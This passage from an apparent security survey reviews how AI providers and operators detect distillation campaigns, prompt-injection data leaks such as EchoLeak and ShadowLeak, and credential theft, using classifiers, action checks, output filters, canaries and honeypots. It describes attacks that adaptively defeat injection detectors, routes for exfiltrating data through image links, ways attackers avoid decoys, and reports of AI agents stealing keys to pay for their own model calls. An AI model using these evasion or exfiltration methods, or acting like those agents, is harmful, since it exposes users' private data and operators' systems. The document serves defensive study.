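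Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, this method ranked the others within 20 minutes. For several common ways of rotating accounts, it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen outside account 92% to 100% of the time. The tests used a live model server and a log of real traffic containing up to 3,069 accounts.

An attacker can avoid detection by tying each program to one account. This doesn't slow the campaign if the provider's limits are loose, but under tight limits, with few programs running, it reduced the campaign to 55% to 61% of its normal speed. Timing also has the same weakness as topics, because a company that spreads one job over several of its own accounts produces the same pattern as an attacker.

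### Making the answers less useful for training

Providers can also make their answers less useful for training a copy, which reduces the harm from campaigns they fail to detect. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) does this by controlling the random choices a language model makes as it writes. These choices can produce differently worded answers to the same question, and that variety helps a student model learn.

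The method sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions from each group an account has asked. The group and the count together determine the random choices. An account that asks the same question twice gets two independent answers, as usual. But if 50 accounts each ask it once, they all get the same answer, so the attacker learns no more from 50 paid answers than from one.

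The researchers gave a large model each problem in ten different wordings and trained smaller models on the answers. The random choices for matching questions agreed only 70% of the time, so the method had to work with imperfect grouping.

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on normal answers | Trained on linked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
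| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept 56% to 81% of their gains, so the method slows copying but doesn't stop it. It might work less well against an attacker who asks each problem only once, because there would be fewer repeated answers to link. Diao and colleagues also note that an attacker who worked out the groups could send similar questions from a single account.

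Honest users with one account get answers as good and as varied as before. Researchers who test a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access without the links.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a defence of the same name that acts only on accounts the provider already suspects. It applies to services that return a score for each possible answer, such as 80% for A and 15% for B. These scores are more useful for training a copy of the model than the chosen answer alone. The defence adds random noise to the scores, and the provider decides how much accuracy the suspect should keep.

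In one test, the model being copied answered 72.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With noise set to preserve about 75% of that accuracy, two of the three student models scored slightly lower after training than before. The smallest still gained 2.3 points, compared with 7.0 without noise.

The attacker can send each question several times and average the noise away. In a test with image classifiers, sending each image 16 times raised the copy's accuracy from about 50% to 60.4%, almost the same as without the defence. Caliber can prevent this by adding the same noise whenever an input is repeated. The attacker then has to find or write near-duplicates, which takes more work but is possible. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on free-form text, the usual output of a chatbot.

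The provider harms honest customers when it flags them by mistake. At the 75% setting, a flagged customer running the MMLU test would measure the model at about 53% instead of 72%, and might choose a competitor's model. Khilar's results suggest that customers running benchmarks are among the most likely to be flagged. Many of the attacker's accounts would still receive clean scores, since even hollowed selection identified only about half of the colluders in the campaigns it caught.

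## Experiments on detecting hidden instructions and data leaks in AI assistants

An assistant that reads email can leak a company's files without anyone stealing a password or sending an unusual number of queries. The leak appears in the logs as a short sequence: an outsider's text enters the model's context, the assistant reads private data, and something then contacts an address outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

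### EchoLeak in the logs

The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attacker could exploit it by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions, and puts confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then loads the image automatically.

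Three safeguards failed. An injection classifier failed to flag the email because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed a less common link format. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request.

The table matches each step to a log entry, using the field names Microsoft now documents for Copilot's audit log. The log may have looked different in early 2025.

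| Step | Log entry | What EchoLeak would leave there |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail server log | An outside sender |
| Copilot reads the email | Copilot audit log, AccessedResources | The email's identifier, with XPIADetected (the injection flag) set to false |
| Copilot reads a private file | The same field | The file's name and location, and its SensitivityLabelId if the company labels files |
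| The answer contains the image | Copilot audit log, Messages | An identifier for the answer, without its text |
| The browser loads the image | Browser or proxy log | A request to a Microsoft address |

The second and third entries are easy to find together, but the pair is very common because any answer that draws on a supplier's email and an internal file produces it. Contact with an outside address should distinguish the attack, but in EchoLeak that entry showed only a Microsoft domain. A proxy that recorded full addresses could have shown a second address inside the Microsoft one.

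In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, even that entry could be missing. Researchers hid instructions in an email that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool read through its Gmail connection. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

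Neither flaw is known to have harmed customers. Microsoft still rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while its score in the US vulnerability database is 7.5.

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating such cases. TechInformed reports that investigators have to get the text of prompts and answers from a separate tool. The playbook treats a jailbreak flag in the log as a sign of a possible attack, not proof of one. It also recommends checking anyone with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, though heavy users and automated jobs can also exceed that number.

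### Classifiers that read incoming text

The defence that needs the least computation is a small classifier that scores each email, web page or tool result between 0 and 1 before the assistant processes it. If the score passes a threshold, the software discards the text or stops the task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of these classifiers on two simulated workplaces. In AgentDojo, an assistant handles email, bank payments, travel and chat messages. In τ-bench, it serves customers of a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, to collect results known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the calls again, and labeled each changed result an injection.

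The table shows some of the results. The first two columns of figures use each classifier's standard threshold. The other three use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Classifier | False positives, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
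| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard would stop 60% of harmless tasks, because a single false alarm stops a task and each task involves three or four tool results on average. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message that merely confirmed a password change.

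A detector's score on one benchmark poorly predicted its score on another. Liu found that PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, which probably explains why it came first on BIPIA but almost last on AgentDojo. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those attacks and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembled tool results, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

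False-positive rates carried over between the two workplaces much better than detection rates did. An operator can also measure false-positive rates with little effort on the assistant's past tool results.

Liu used attacks from benchmarks, whereas Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 32,187 injections that a browsing agent had encountered on live websites. They placed each injection in a rewritten copy of its page and made a second copy without the injection, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning which topics attackers prefer.

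On the HTML versions, the researchers' accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but flagged 14% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of harmless pages and caught about 80% of injections. A small classifier that the researchers trained caught 98% and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, at a cost of about 18 cents per 1,000 pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, about 7% of the small classifier's alarms would be real, compared with under 1% of GPT-6 Astra's.

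The small classifier had an advantage because it trained on other pages from the same collection, as PIGuard had with BIPIA. The collection also contains only pages that an existing classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged, so it lacks the injections that got past both, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

The experiment also supports running detection as a separate step. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to check it.

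### Attackers who adapt to the detector

These detection rates are for attacks written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences, four of them detectors, with methods chosen for each one. To attack the detectors, a program wrote an injection, received the detector's score and verdict, and revised the text until the attack worked.

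The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human contestants found injections that beat every defence they faced. Many successful injections looked like routine office rules, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked ordinary messages. In an earlier test described in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), attacks broke all eight defences more than half the time.

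An attacker who can see the detector's score has a large advantage. This access is realistic if the attacker can download the same classifier and practise on it, as with a substitute model.

Some filters have done better against adaptive attacks that their own designers wrote. *MINE* (2026) describes one that removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest of the document. An attacker who knew its settings succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. Blacklight, the image detector, also did well in its designers' tests before outsiders beat it. A low attack success rate can also be misleading on its own. In the *MINE* test, two competing defences stopped most attacks by discarding the document, and on one dataset they answered under 10% of questions correctly.

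Newer models are harder to fool even without a detector, but some attacks still succeed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that under 1% of the attacks from a public contest work against recent Gemini models. They then had 16 AI agents share notes as they attacked each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon followed the injected instructions in 34 scenarios, and each of three leading open-weight models did so in 99.

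Attack success depended heavily on the attacker's model. With 150 attempts per scenario, attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash never beat Gemini 4 Argon, while those running on Argon itself beat it in 13 scenarios. An operator's test results could therefore go out of date when a stronger model is released, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

These rates probably overstate the risk to a Gemini customer, because the researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model. The injected instructions were also for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, the agents' attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios using 25 attempts.

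### Checks on actions and destinations

A second kind of defence checks what the assistant tries to do rather than the wording of the email. If an employee asks for a summary of today's mail, a policy might let the assistant read messages but not send them. An injected instruction to email a file then fails even if the model follows it, and the refused call gives the operator a specific event to investigate.

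Progent, a program of this kind, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the test with a small open-weight model. They also tried an adaptive attack on Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes the rules and may loosen them during a task.

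| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because wording mild enough to work on the rule-writer was too mild to work on the assistant. The test covered only one attack on one weak model, and the company behind it is building a security product on the same approach. The result is encouraging, but the test was much less thorough than Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the classifiers.

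The last column shows the drop in completed tasks. With Progent, the assistant completed about 40% fewer tasks than it did undefended. The drop was smaller for CaMeL, a stricter system that records where each piece of data came from. In its designers' tests, the assistant completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and CaMeL blocked every attack of the kinds it was designed to stop.

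A check on actions is weaker if it depends on how a model behaves. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears again. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when their program was given that information.

Even fixed rules about an assistant's actions cannot handle every case. An employee may want the assistant to read an outsider's email and add any meeting request to the calendar, which requires letting the outsider's text cause an action. Such rules also don't stop an injection that only makes a summary false. CaMeL's designers showed that their system could leak data indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker triggers on purpose.

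A simpler method is to check the web addresses an agent tries to open. OpenAI lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent index has already found it on the public web. An address with stolen text attached is usually new, so it fails the check and the user sees a warning. An attacker might still leak a little information through which public addresses the agent opens. OpenAI describes the check as one of several layers of defense, and the company says it watches for attempts to get around the check.

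### Scanning answers for secrets

The third kind of detector scans the assistant's answer before the user receives it. The simplest version searches for exact copies of known secrets, or for strings formatted like a password or key, as Elastic's rule for AWS credentials does.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an output filter written in ordinary program code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret the researchers had planted.

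The 15,000 attacks were not independent, because each round built on earlier ones. If they had been, the result would put the leak rate for attacks of that kind below about 0.02%. The task also suited a filter, because the operator knew which secrets to look for. A takeover plan would be harder to filter, because it has no fixed format and a model can paraphrase it. Simple encoding can also hide a key from a filter that looks for exact text.

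A leak rate of zero also doesn't measure how many harmless answers a filter blocks. A search for one exact secret should rarely be wrong, but a search for anything that looks like a password will also match example keys in programming manuals. To make such alarms more useful, Microsoft's playbook links an alert about credentials in a model's answer to any listing of the account's keys within an hour.

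### Attempts to extract training data and system prompts

Training-data extraction means making a model reproduce text it learned from. At the example company, which retrains its model on staff conversations, an employee could type the likely opening of a colleague's message and ask the model to continue it. Someone doing this systematically would send many such openings, or repeat the same one to get different continuations.

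The log might then show repeated beginnings, few real questions and unusually long answers. A long passage that matches a training document word for word is stronger evidence. The company can search for such matches because it has the training data, but it must first exclude the documents that the chatbot retrieved for that question, since the chatbot may legitimately quote them. Standard contract clauses will also match.

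System prompts are easier to protect in one respect, because the operator knows the exact text and can compare every answer with it. An attacker could defeat a word-for-word comparison by asking the model to translate or summarize the prompt. Requests for the prompt may still stand out, since few employees ask a chatbot to repeat everything above their question.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be sensitive: if a model was trained on the files of patients with one disease, membership reveals a person's diagnosis. A common method relies on models giving higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. If the service returns these scores, the attacker may need only a few queries per record, and each can look like normal use.

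If the service returns only labels, the attacker can send many slightly altered copies of the record and see how often the label changes. Those copies would resemble the runs of similar queries that Blacklight is designed to detect. But Blacklight's tests used adversarial images, so they don't show how often it would detect membership inference or how many harmless users it would flag. The evidence that query logs reveal these attacks therefore comes mostly from reasoning about how the attacks work. A manager preparing an appraisal could also ask many questions about one person.

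According to Nasr and colleagues, defences that try to hide membership are among those that looked strong until researchers tried better attacks.

### Closing the way out or watching it

Blocking the routes by which data can leave an assistant works even when no classifier recognises the injection. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023 with a browser rule against loading images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, whose author had reported the flaw. Amazon stopped its Q assistant from displaying links, as *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. In 2026, researchers used Claude's web tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetched, Willison (2026) reports.

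*The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a post on the security blog trackr.live, argues that the main defence should be on outgoing requests, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways but has far fewer ways to send data out. The experiments support this, though researchers have run few adaptive tests of fixed rules on actions and outputs. The rules held in those tests, while adaptive attackers beat the text classifiers most of the time.

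However, developers keep overlooking ways for data to leave the system. Before EchoLeak, Copilot had a similar leak through clickable links. The same blog lists two more Copilot leaks with 2026 catalogue numbers. Willison describes another in Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those messages could carry data to an attacker.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the clickable-link flaw and four to fix EchoLeak. Customers couldn't repair either flaw, but if they had known about the flaws, they could have restricted the assistant or watched for leaks. After the fixes, they would have needed logs to check whether anyone had exploited the flaws. Classifiers also need few resources and, as Nasr and colleagues accept, stop some unsophisticated attacks.

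How much to turn off depends on what the assistant is for. The example company's chatbot answers questions about internal documents, so it has little need to load outside images or email strangers. With both turned off, attempts at either would be rare in normal use, and one made soon after the chatbot had read an outsider's text would justify an immediate alarm. An assistant that books travel has to contact new addresses all day, so the same alarm would go off constantly.

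## Field tests with decoy credentials and decoy servers

A canary is a decoy credential, link or record that no legitimate user would touch, so any use of it signals a leak. A typical example is a working AWS key that opens an empty account. Researchers leave canaries where a thief might look and wait for someone to use them. The people who do are real thieves, unlike the attackers in most of the experiments described so far.

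### Why canaries cause few false alarms

A canary largely avoids the base-rate problem because legitimate users have almost no reason to touch it. In the earlier example, 100 of a service's 1,000,000 sessions were hostile. If only ten of those hostile sessions and one curious administrator touched a canary, ten of the 11 alarms (91%) would be real, compared with under 1% for the monitor that caught 90% of attacks. The canary would miss the other 90 attacks, but the operator would have time to investigate every alarm.

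Links cause more false alarms than keys because many programs open links automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a web address where attackers collected data stolen through a malicious software package. The security company Wiz examined the 50 requests kept in the address's log and found that most came from the attackers' own machines, security companies' scanners and sandboxes (isolated computers for running suspicious software). Only three came from real victims. The address was not a canary, but a canary link could attract the same scanners. Some security tools also test keys they find, but they have little reason to then search the account.

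### Tracing a leak to one request

To trace a leak, the operator creates a new secret for each request, sends it only once and records where it went. If someone later uses the secret, the operator can look up which request leaked it.

The example company could hide one AWS key in a payroll document and send a different one in a test question to the chatbot. If someone used the second key, that would suggest a leak from the chatbot's logs, the cloud provider or something between them. If someone used the first, the source would be less clear, because the chatbot may have retrieved the payroll document and sent it to the provider too.

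One canary is rarely enough. If each has a probability q that a thief both copies it and tries it, the chance of seeing at least one used out of n is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 1%, 300 canaries give a 95% chance that at least one is stolen. The formula assumes that thefts are independent, but a thief may copy everything for an hour and nothing for the next week, so the company should spread its canaries over time instead of sending all 300 in one afternoon.

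### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, ran the largest published test of this kind on AI services. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports sending about two million prompts between July and November 2026. The prompts contained planted secrets, including AWS keys, passwords for test servers, private web links and the names of code repositories. Many of them went through routers, which are services that pass each prompt to one of many companies that host models.

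The results indicated that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest break-in dates from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until the researchers told them.

In the largest case, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider, during a few short windows in late October, and the attackers got every request sent in those windows. Some keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, a customer's privacy settings could not have protected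 those requests, because the attackers copied them before the provider applied the settings.

At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt after processing it. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, because these passed through the same systems. That inference is reasonable, but the canaries are evidence only about Dragos's own prompts.

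Other leaks required no break-in, because some resellers kept their customers' prompts. These resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand and tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how the company, a large router, responded. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew no-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model), in some cases only as a precaution. The company says the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and that it is adapting Dragos's method to run the checks continuously.

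### Comparing routes to find the leak

A used canary shows that someone read the prompt, but several companies may have handled it. Researchers can narrow the search by sending similar prompts to the same model by different routes. If canary links leak only when one company runs the model, the leak is probably at that company or further along the route.

Dragos applied this comparison to the Chinese developer MiniMax, whose models other companies also run or resell. Between July and October, someone opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to MiniMax's models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Moore told Reuters that the visits repeatedly came two to three days later from an internet connection in Singapore. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that the visits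 occurred only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

MiniMax then confirmed the comparison's result. The company said its security system had stored links from forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It has since stopped doing this and deleted the stored links. The canaries correctly showed that a system at MiniMax was reading links it had no permission to keep, but could not show whether the purpose was theft, training or a security scan.

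One incident is still unexplained. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted the secret link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored copy of the link alone would explain the post just as well, and MiniMax admits it kept links. The company's statement did not mention the chat or later attempts to download code repositories named in the prompts.

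Comparing routes can be misleading when some contain hidden intermediaries. One router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the resellers' marketplace, so a customer who found a leak might have blamed the wrong company. To find such intermediaries, Dragos put an image link in each request, which revealed the address of every system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system in its own, so the resulting message revealed the chain of systems. Of about 2,000 routes that Dragos traced this way, several hundred included a system it could not identify.

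Even when a comparison identifies the right company, it doesn't explain how the leak happened. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the explanations of three providers:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a repository credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts.
- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that processed requests for one model.
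- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service for more than five months.

A canary in any of these prompts could have produced much the same alarm.

The results do not support a ranking of providers either. Dragos has not named the three providers that attackers broke into, and OpenRouter has not named the three it removed. ENTER.CO lists the removed companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, lists Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Miller notes that providers like Phala, which process prompts inside protected hardware, carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three, but one company is too little evidence that this kind of provider leaks more than others. A provider where nobody used a canary isn't necessarily safe, because a thief may have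 copied the prompts and ignored the keys.

### What the thieves did with the keys

The planted AWS keys opened accounts with full logging, so Dragos could see what the thieves tried after logging in. KBY Technologies gives the steps in this order:

1. They tested whether the key worked, in some cases within hours.
2. They listed the account's S3 buckets, the containers in which AWS customers store files.
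3. They searched Secrets Manager and Parameter Store, where companies keep passwords and settings for their software.
4. They tried to enable hosted models on Bedrock.
5. They tried to create Bedrock API keys.
6. They tried to add new users to the account, which would have kept them in after the owner disabled the stolen key.

The thieves made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, or at least a hundred per stolen key on average. An operator can watch real keys for the same sequence. Listing files, the second step, is weak evidence on its own because ordinary software does it all the time, but there is no reason to use a chatbot's key to look for passwords or create users. The thieves may have reached the later steps only because the accounts were empty. In a real account, a thief who found customer files at the second step might have stopped to copy them.

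Thieves who mainly want to run models take fewer steps. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, describes two criminal platforms that test stolen AWS keys. The platforms first call GetCallerIdentity, which identifies the key's owner. They then list the available models and try several of Anthropic's with InvokeModel. Other tools McCloskey found use Converse instead, so a detection rule that covers only one of these commands would miss some thieves. Elastic's rule for long-term keys covers both. Two scripts tested keys in several AWS regions, so an operator should search the logs of regions it doesn't normally use.

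A program's user agent, the name recorded for it in the log, is a less reliable indicator. On 1 November, the attacker behind two of the three break-ins began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing security, to confirm that stolen keys still worked. Some calls had the user agents "artex-agent" and "artex-judge-r121". An alarm on either name would probably be correct, but Dragos found these names in only a small fraction of the traffic.

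### Time from leak to first use

Several other tests measured how soon thieves try a leaked key. The security company Entro deliberately leaked working AWS credentials with limited permissions. In Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes in the fastest case.

Automated thieves can use stolen keys even faster. A post on the blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes a network of decoy web servers from which one operator stole 53 canary AWS credentials over six days. The thief's script tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing them. It searched for files in which developers tend to leave keys for AI services, such as ".env.openai" and ".claude.json", while posing as between 43 and 473 different programs in each run. In one case, the machine that tried the key had never contacted the decoy network. Because the key was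 unique, it linked that machine to the one that stole it, a connection an ordinary log would not have shown.

| Test | Where the thief found the key | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| ai.rud.is | Files on decoy web servers | Within 10 seconds of the theft |
| Entro | Deliberate leaks | 17 minutes on average after the leak |
| Dragos | Prompts sent to AI providers | Within hours, for some keys |

The tests measured time from different starting events and put the keys in different places, so these figures don't show that thieves are getting faster. A thief who takes keys from a provider's traffic also has to find them among all the other text.

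Thieves may try a key long before they use it heavily. The security company Permiso left a key on the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2024. SC Media reports that someone tried it within minutes, but heavy use began about 40 days later, with 75,000 prompts in two days. An owner who noticed the first attempt would have had more than a month to disable the key. This is a single case, and other thieves might begin heavy use immediately.

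AI agents can now search for leaked credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers at the security company GitGuardian gave the agent ARTEX a simulated repository containing nine credentials. The agent started looking for them within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials, and found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. One of the eight was an AWS key that, in the simulated history, a developer had deleted in the next change. Old versions of files therefore seem a good place for canaries, since people have little reason to take a key from them during ordinary work.

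### Decoy model servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that records everything visitors send. Honeypots for AI systems imitate model servers, the gateways in front of them, or tools for building agents.

Many visitors to decoy servers only try to find out which model is running. According to SecurityWeek, the security company GreyNoise recorded a campaign that began on 28 December 2025 and tried more than 70 model endpoints. GreyNoise counted 80,469 sessions in 11 days, all from two internet addresses, so the total is better evidence of how intensively one group searched than of how many groups were searching.

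The prompts were harmless. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that the attackers sent "hi" 32,716 times. They also asked how many states there are in the United States, about 27,000 times according to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026). Models answer that question differently enough that an attacker can tell some of them apart. No prompt classifier should flag "hi" from an employee in the example company's log, but on a decoy server the same word is a sign of probing because no employees use the server.

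*How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports the same question in the honeypot logs of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Stevens thinks the senders want to use open models, not necessarily to break into them. GreyNoise's Bob Rudis told IT Brew that a list of open models would also be valuable to brokers who sell access.

According to Zenity Labs, a visitor probing a server typically checks whether it is running and which software version it has, then asks which model it hosts, and finally tests what the model can do. An operator who sees the first two steps on a real server may still have time to block outside access before anyone uses it.

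Other visitors attack the software around the model. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports prompts designed to make an agent run a command on its own computer. The attackers couldn't see the result, so they used a separate channel to find out whether the command had worked. On a real system, that channel may show up in the outgoing traffic even if the prompt looks harmless. In a 72-hour test in May 2026, described on longform.social, visitors looked for credentials and configuration files far more often than for models. They also tried non-standard ports (a port is a numbered connection point on a server), so moving a model to one offers little protection.

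Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes ARTEX agents that stole keys for AI services and used them to pay for their own model calls. Some agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy gateways that included records of what they had been doing. Amazon learned from these records about a campaign that had begun on 3 October, and disrupted it on 5 November. The records named hundreds of targets, but the agents hadn't necessarily broken into them.

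### Attackers who avoid decoys

Decoys mostly attract opportunists who try every key and every open server they find. As a precaution, the thief in the ai.rud.is post first requested a made-up page whose name marked it as a test for leaked AWS keys. A real server would normally reply that the page doesn't exist, while a crude decoy might return something anyway. The thief still took 53 decoy keys, but a more careful one might have left without trying any.

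The times in the table describe thieves who use the credentials they find. An operator can't apply these times to a competitor or spy who steals prompts for the business plans they contain, because that person has no reason to use an AWS key. The times also don't measure damage, since the decoy accounts held nothing of value.

NVIDIA has proposed a canary to detect theft of the model itself. Some models are stored in Pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens the file, so the owner can add code that sends a signal. The signal could not be sent if the thief opened the file on a computer without an internet connection.

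## What AI providers have observed in distillation campaigns

Companies that run large language models have also searched their own traffic for campaigns to copy their models, and since early 2026 some have published what they found. Their reports cover real attackers working at full scale.

### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its model Claude to three Chinese developers: DeepSeek (about 150,000), Moonshot (3.4 million) and MiniMax (13 million). The developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging about 700 exchanges per account.

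Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A single request could look like one any business might write. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because customer-service software may put the same instructions at the top of every request. But the company behind that software would normally use one account, or a few in its own name.

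Other signals came from outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggested that one program was dividing the work among them. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of several types, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

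Signals like these can identify the few accounts that Khilar's monitor needed in order to find the rest. Anthropic doesn't say which signal it noticed first, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts alone would have been enough.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. After a launch, an operator could look for groups of accounts that switch to the new model together. Many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so the operator would need other evidence too.

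### Larger campaigns and spare accounts

By summer the campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes distillation by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

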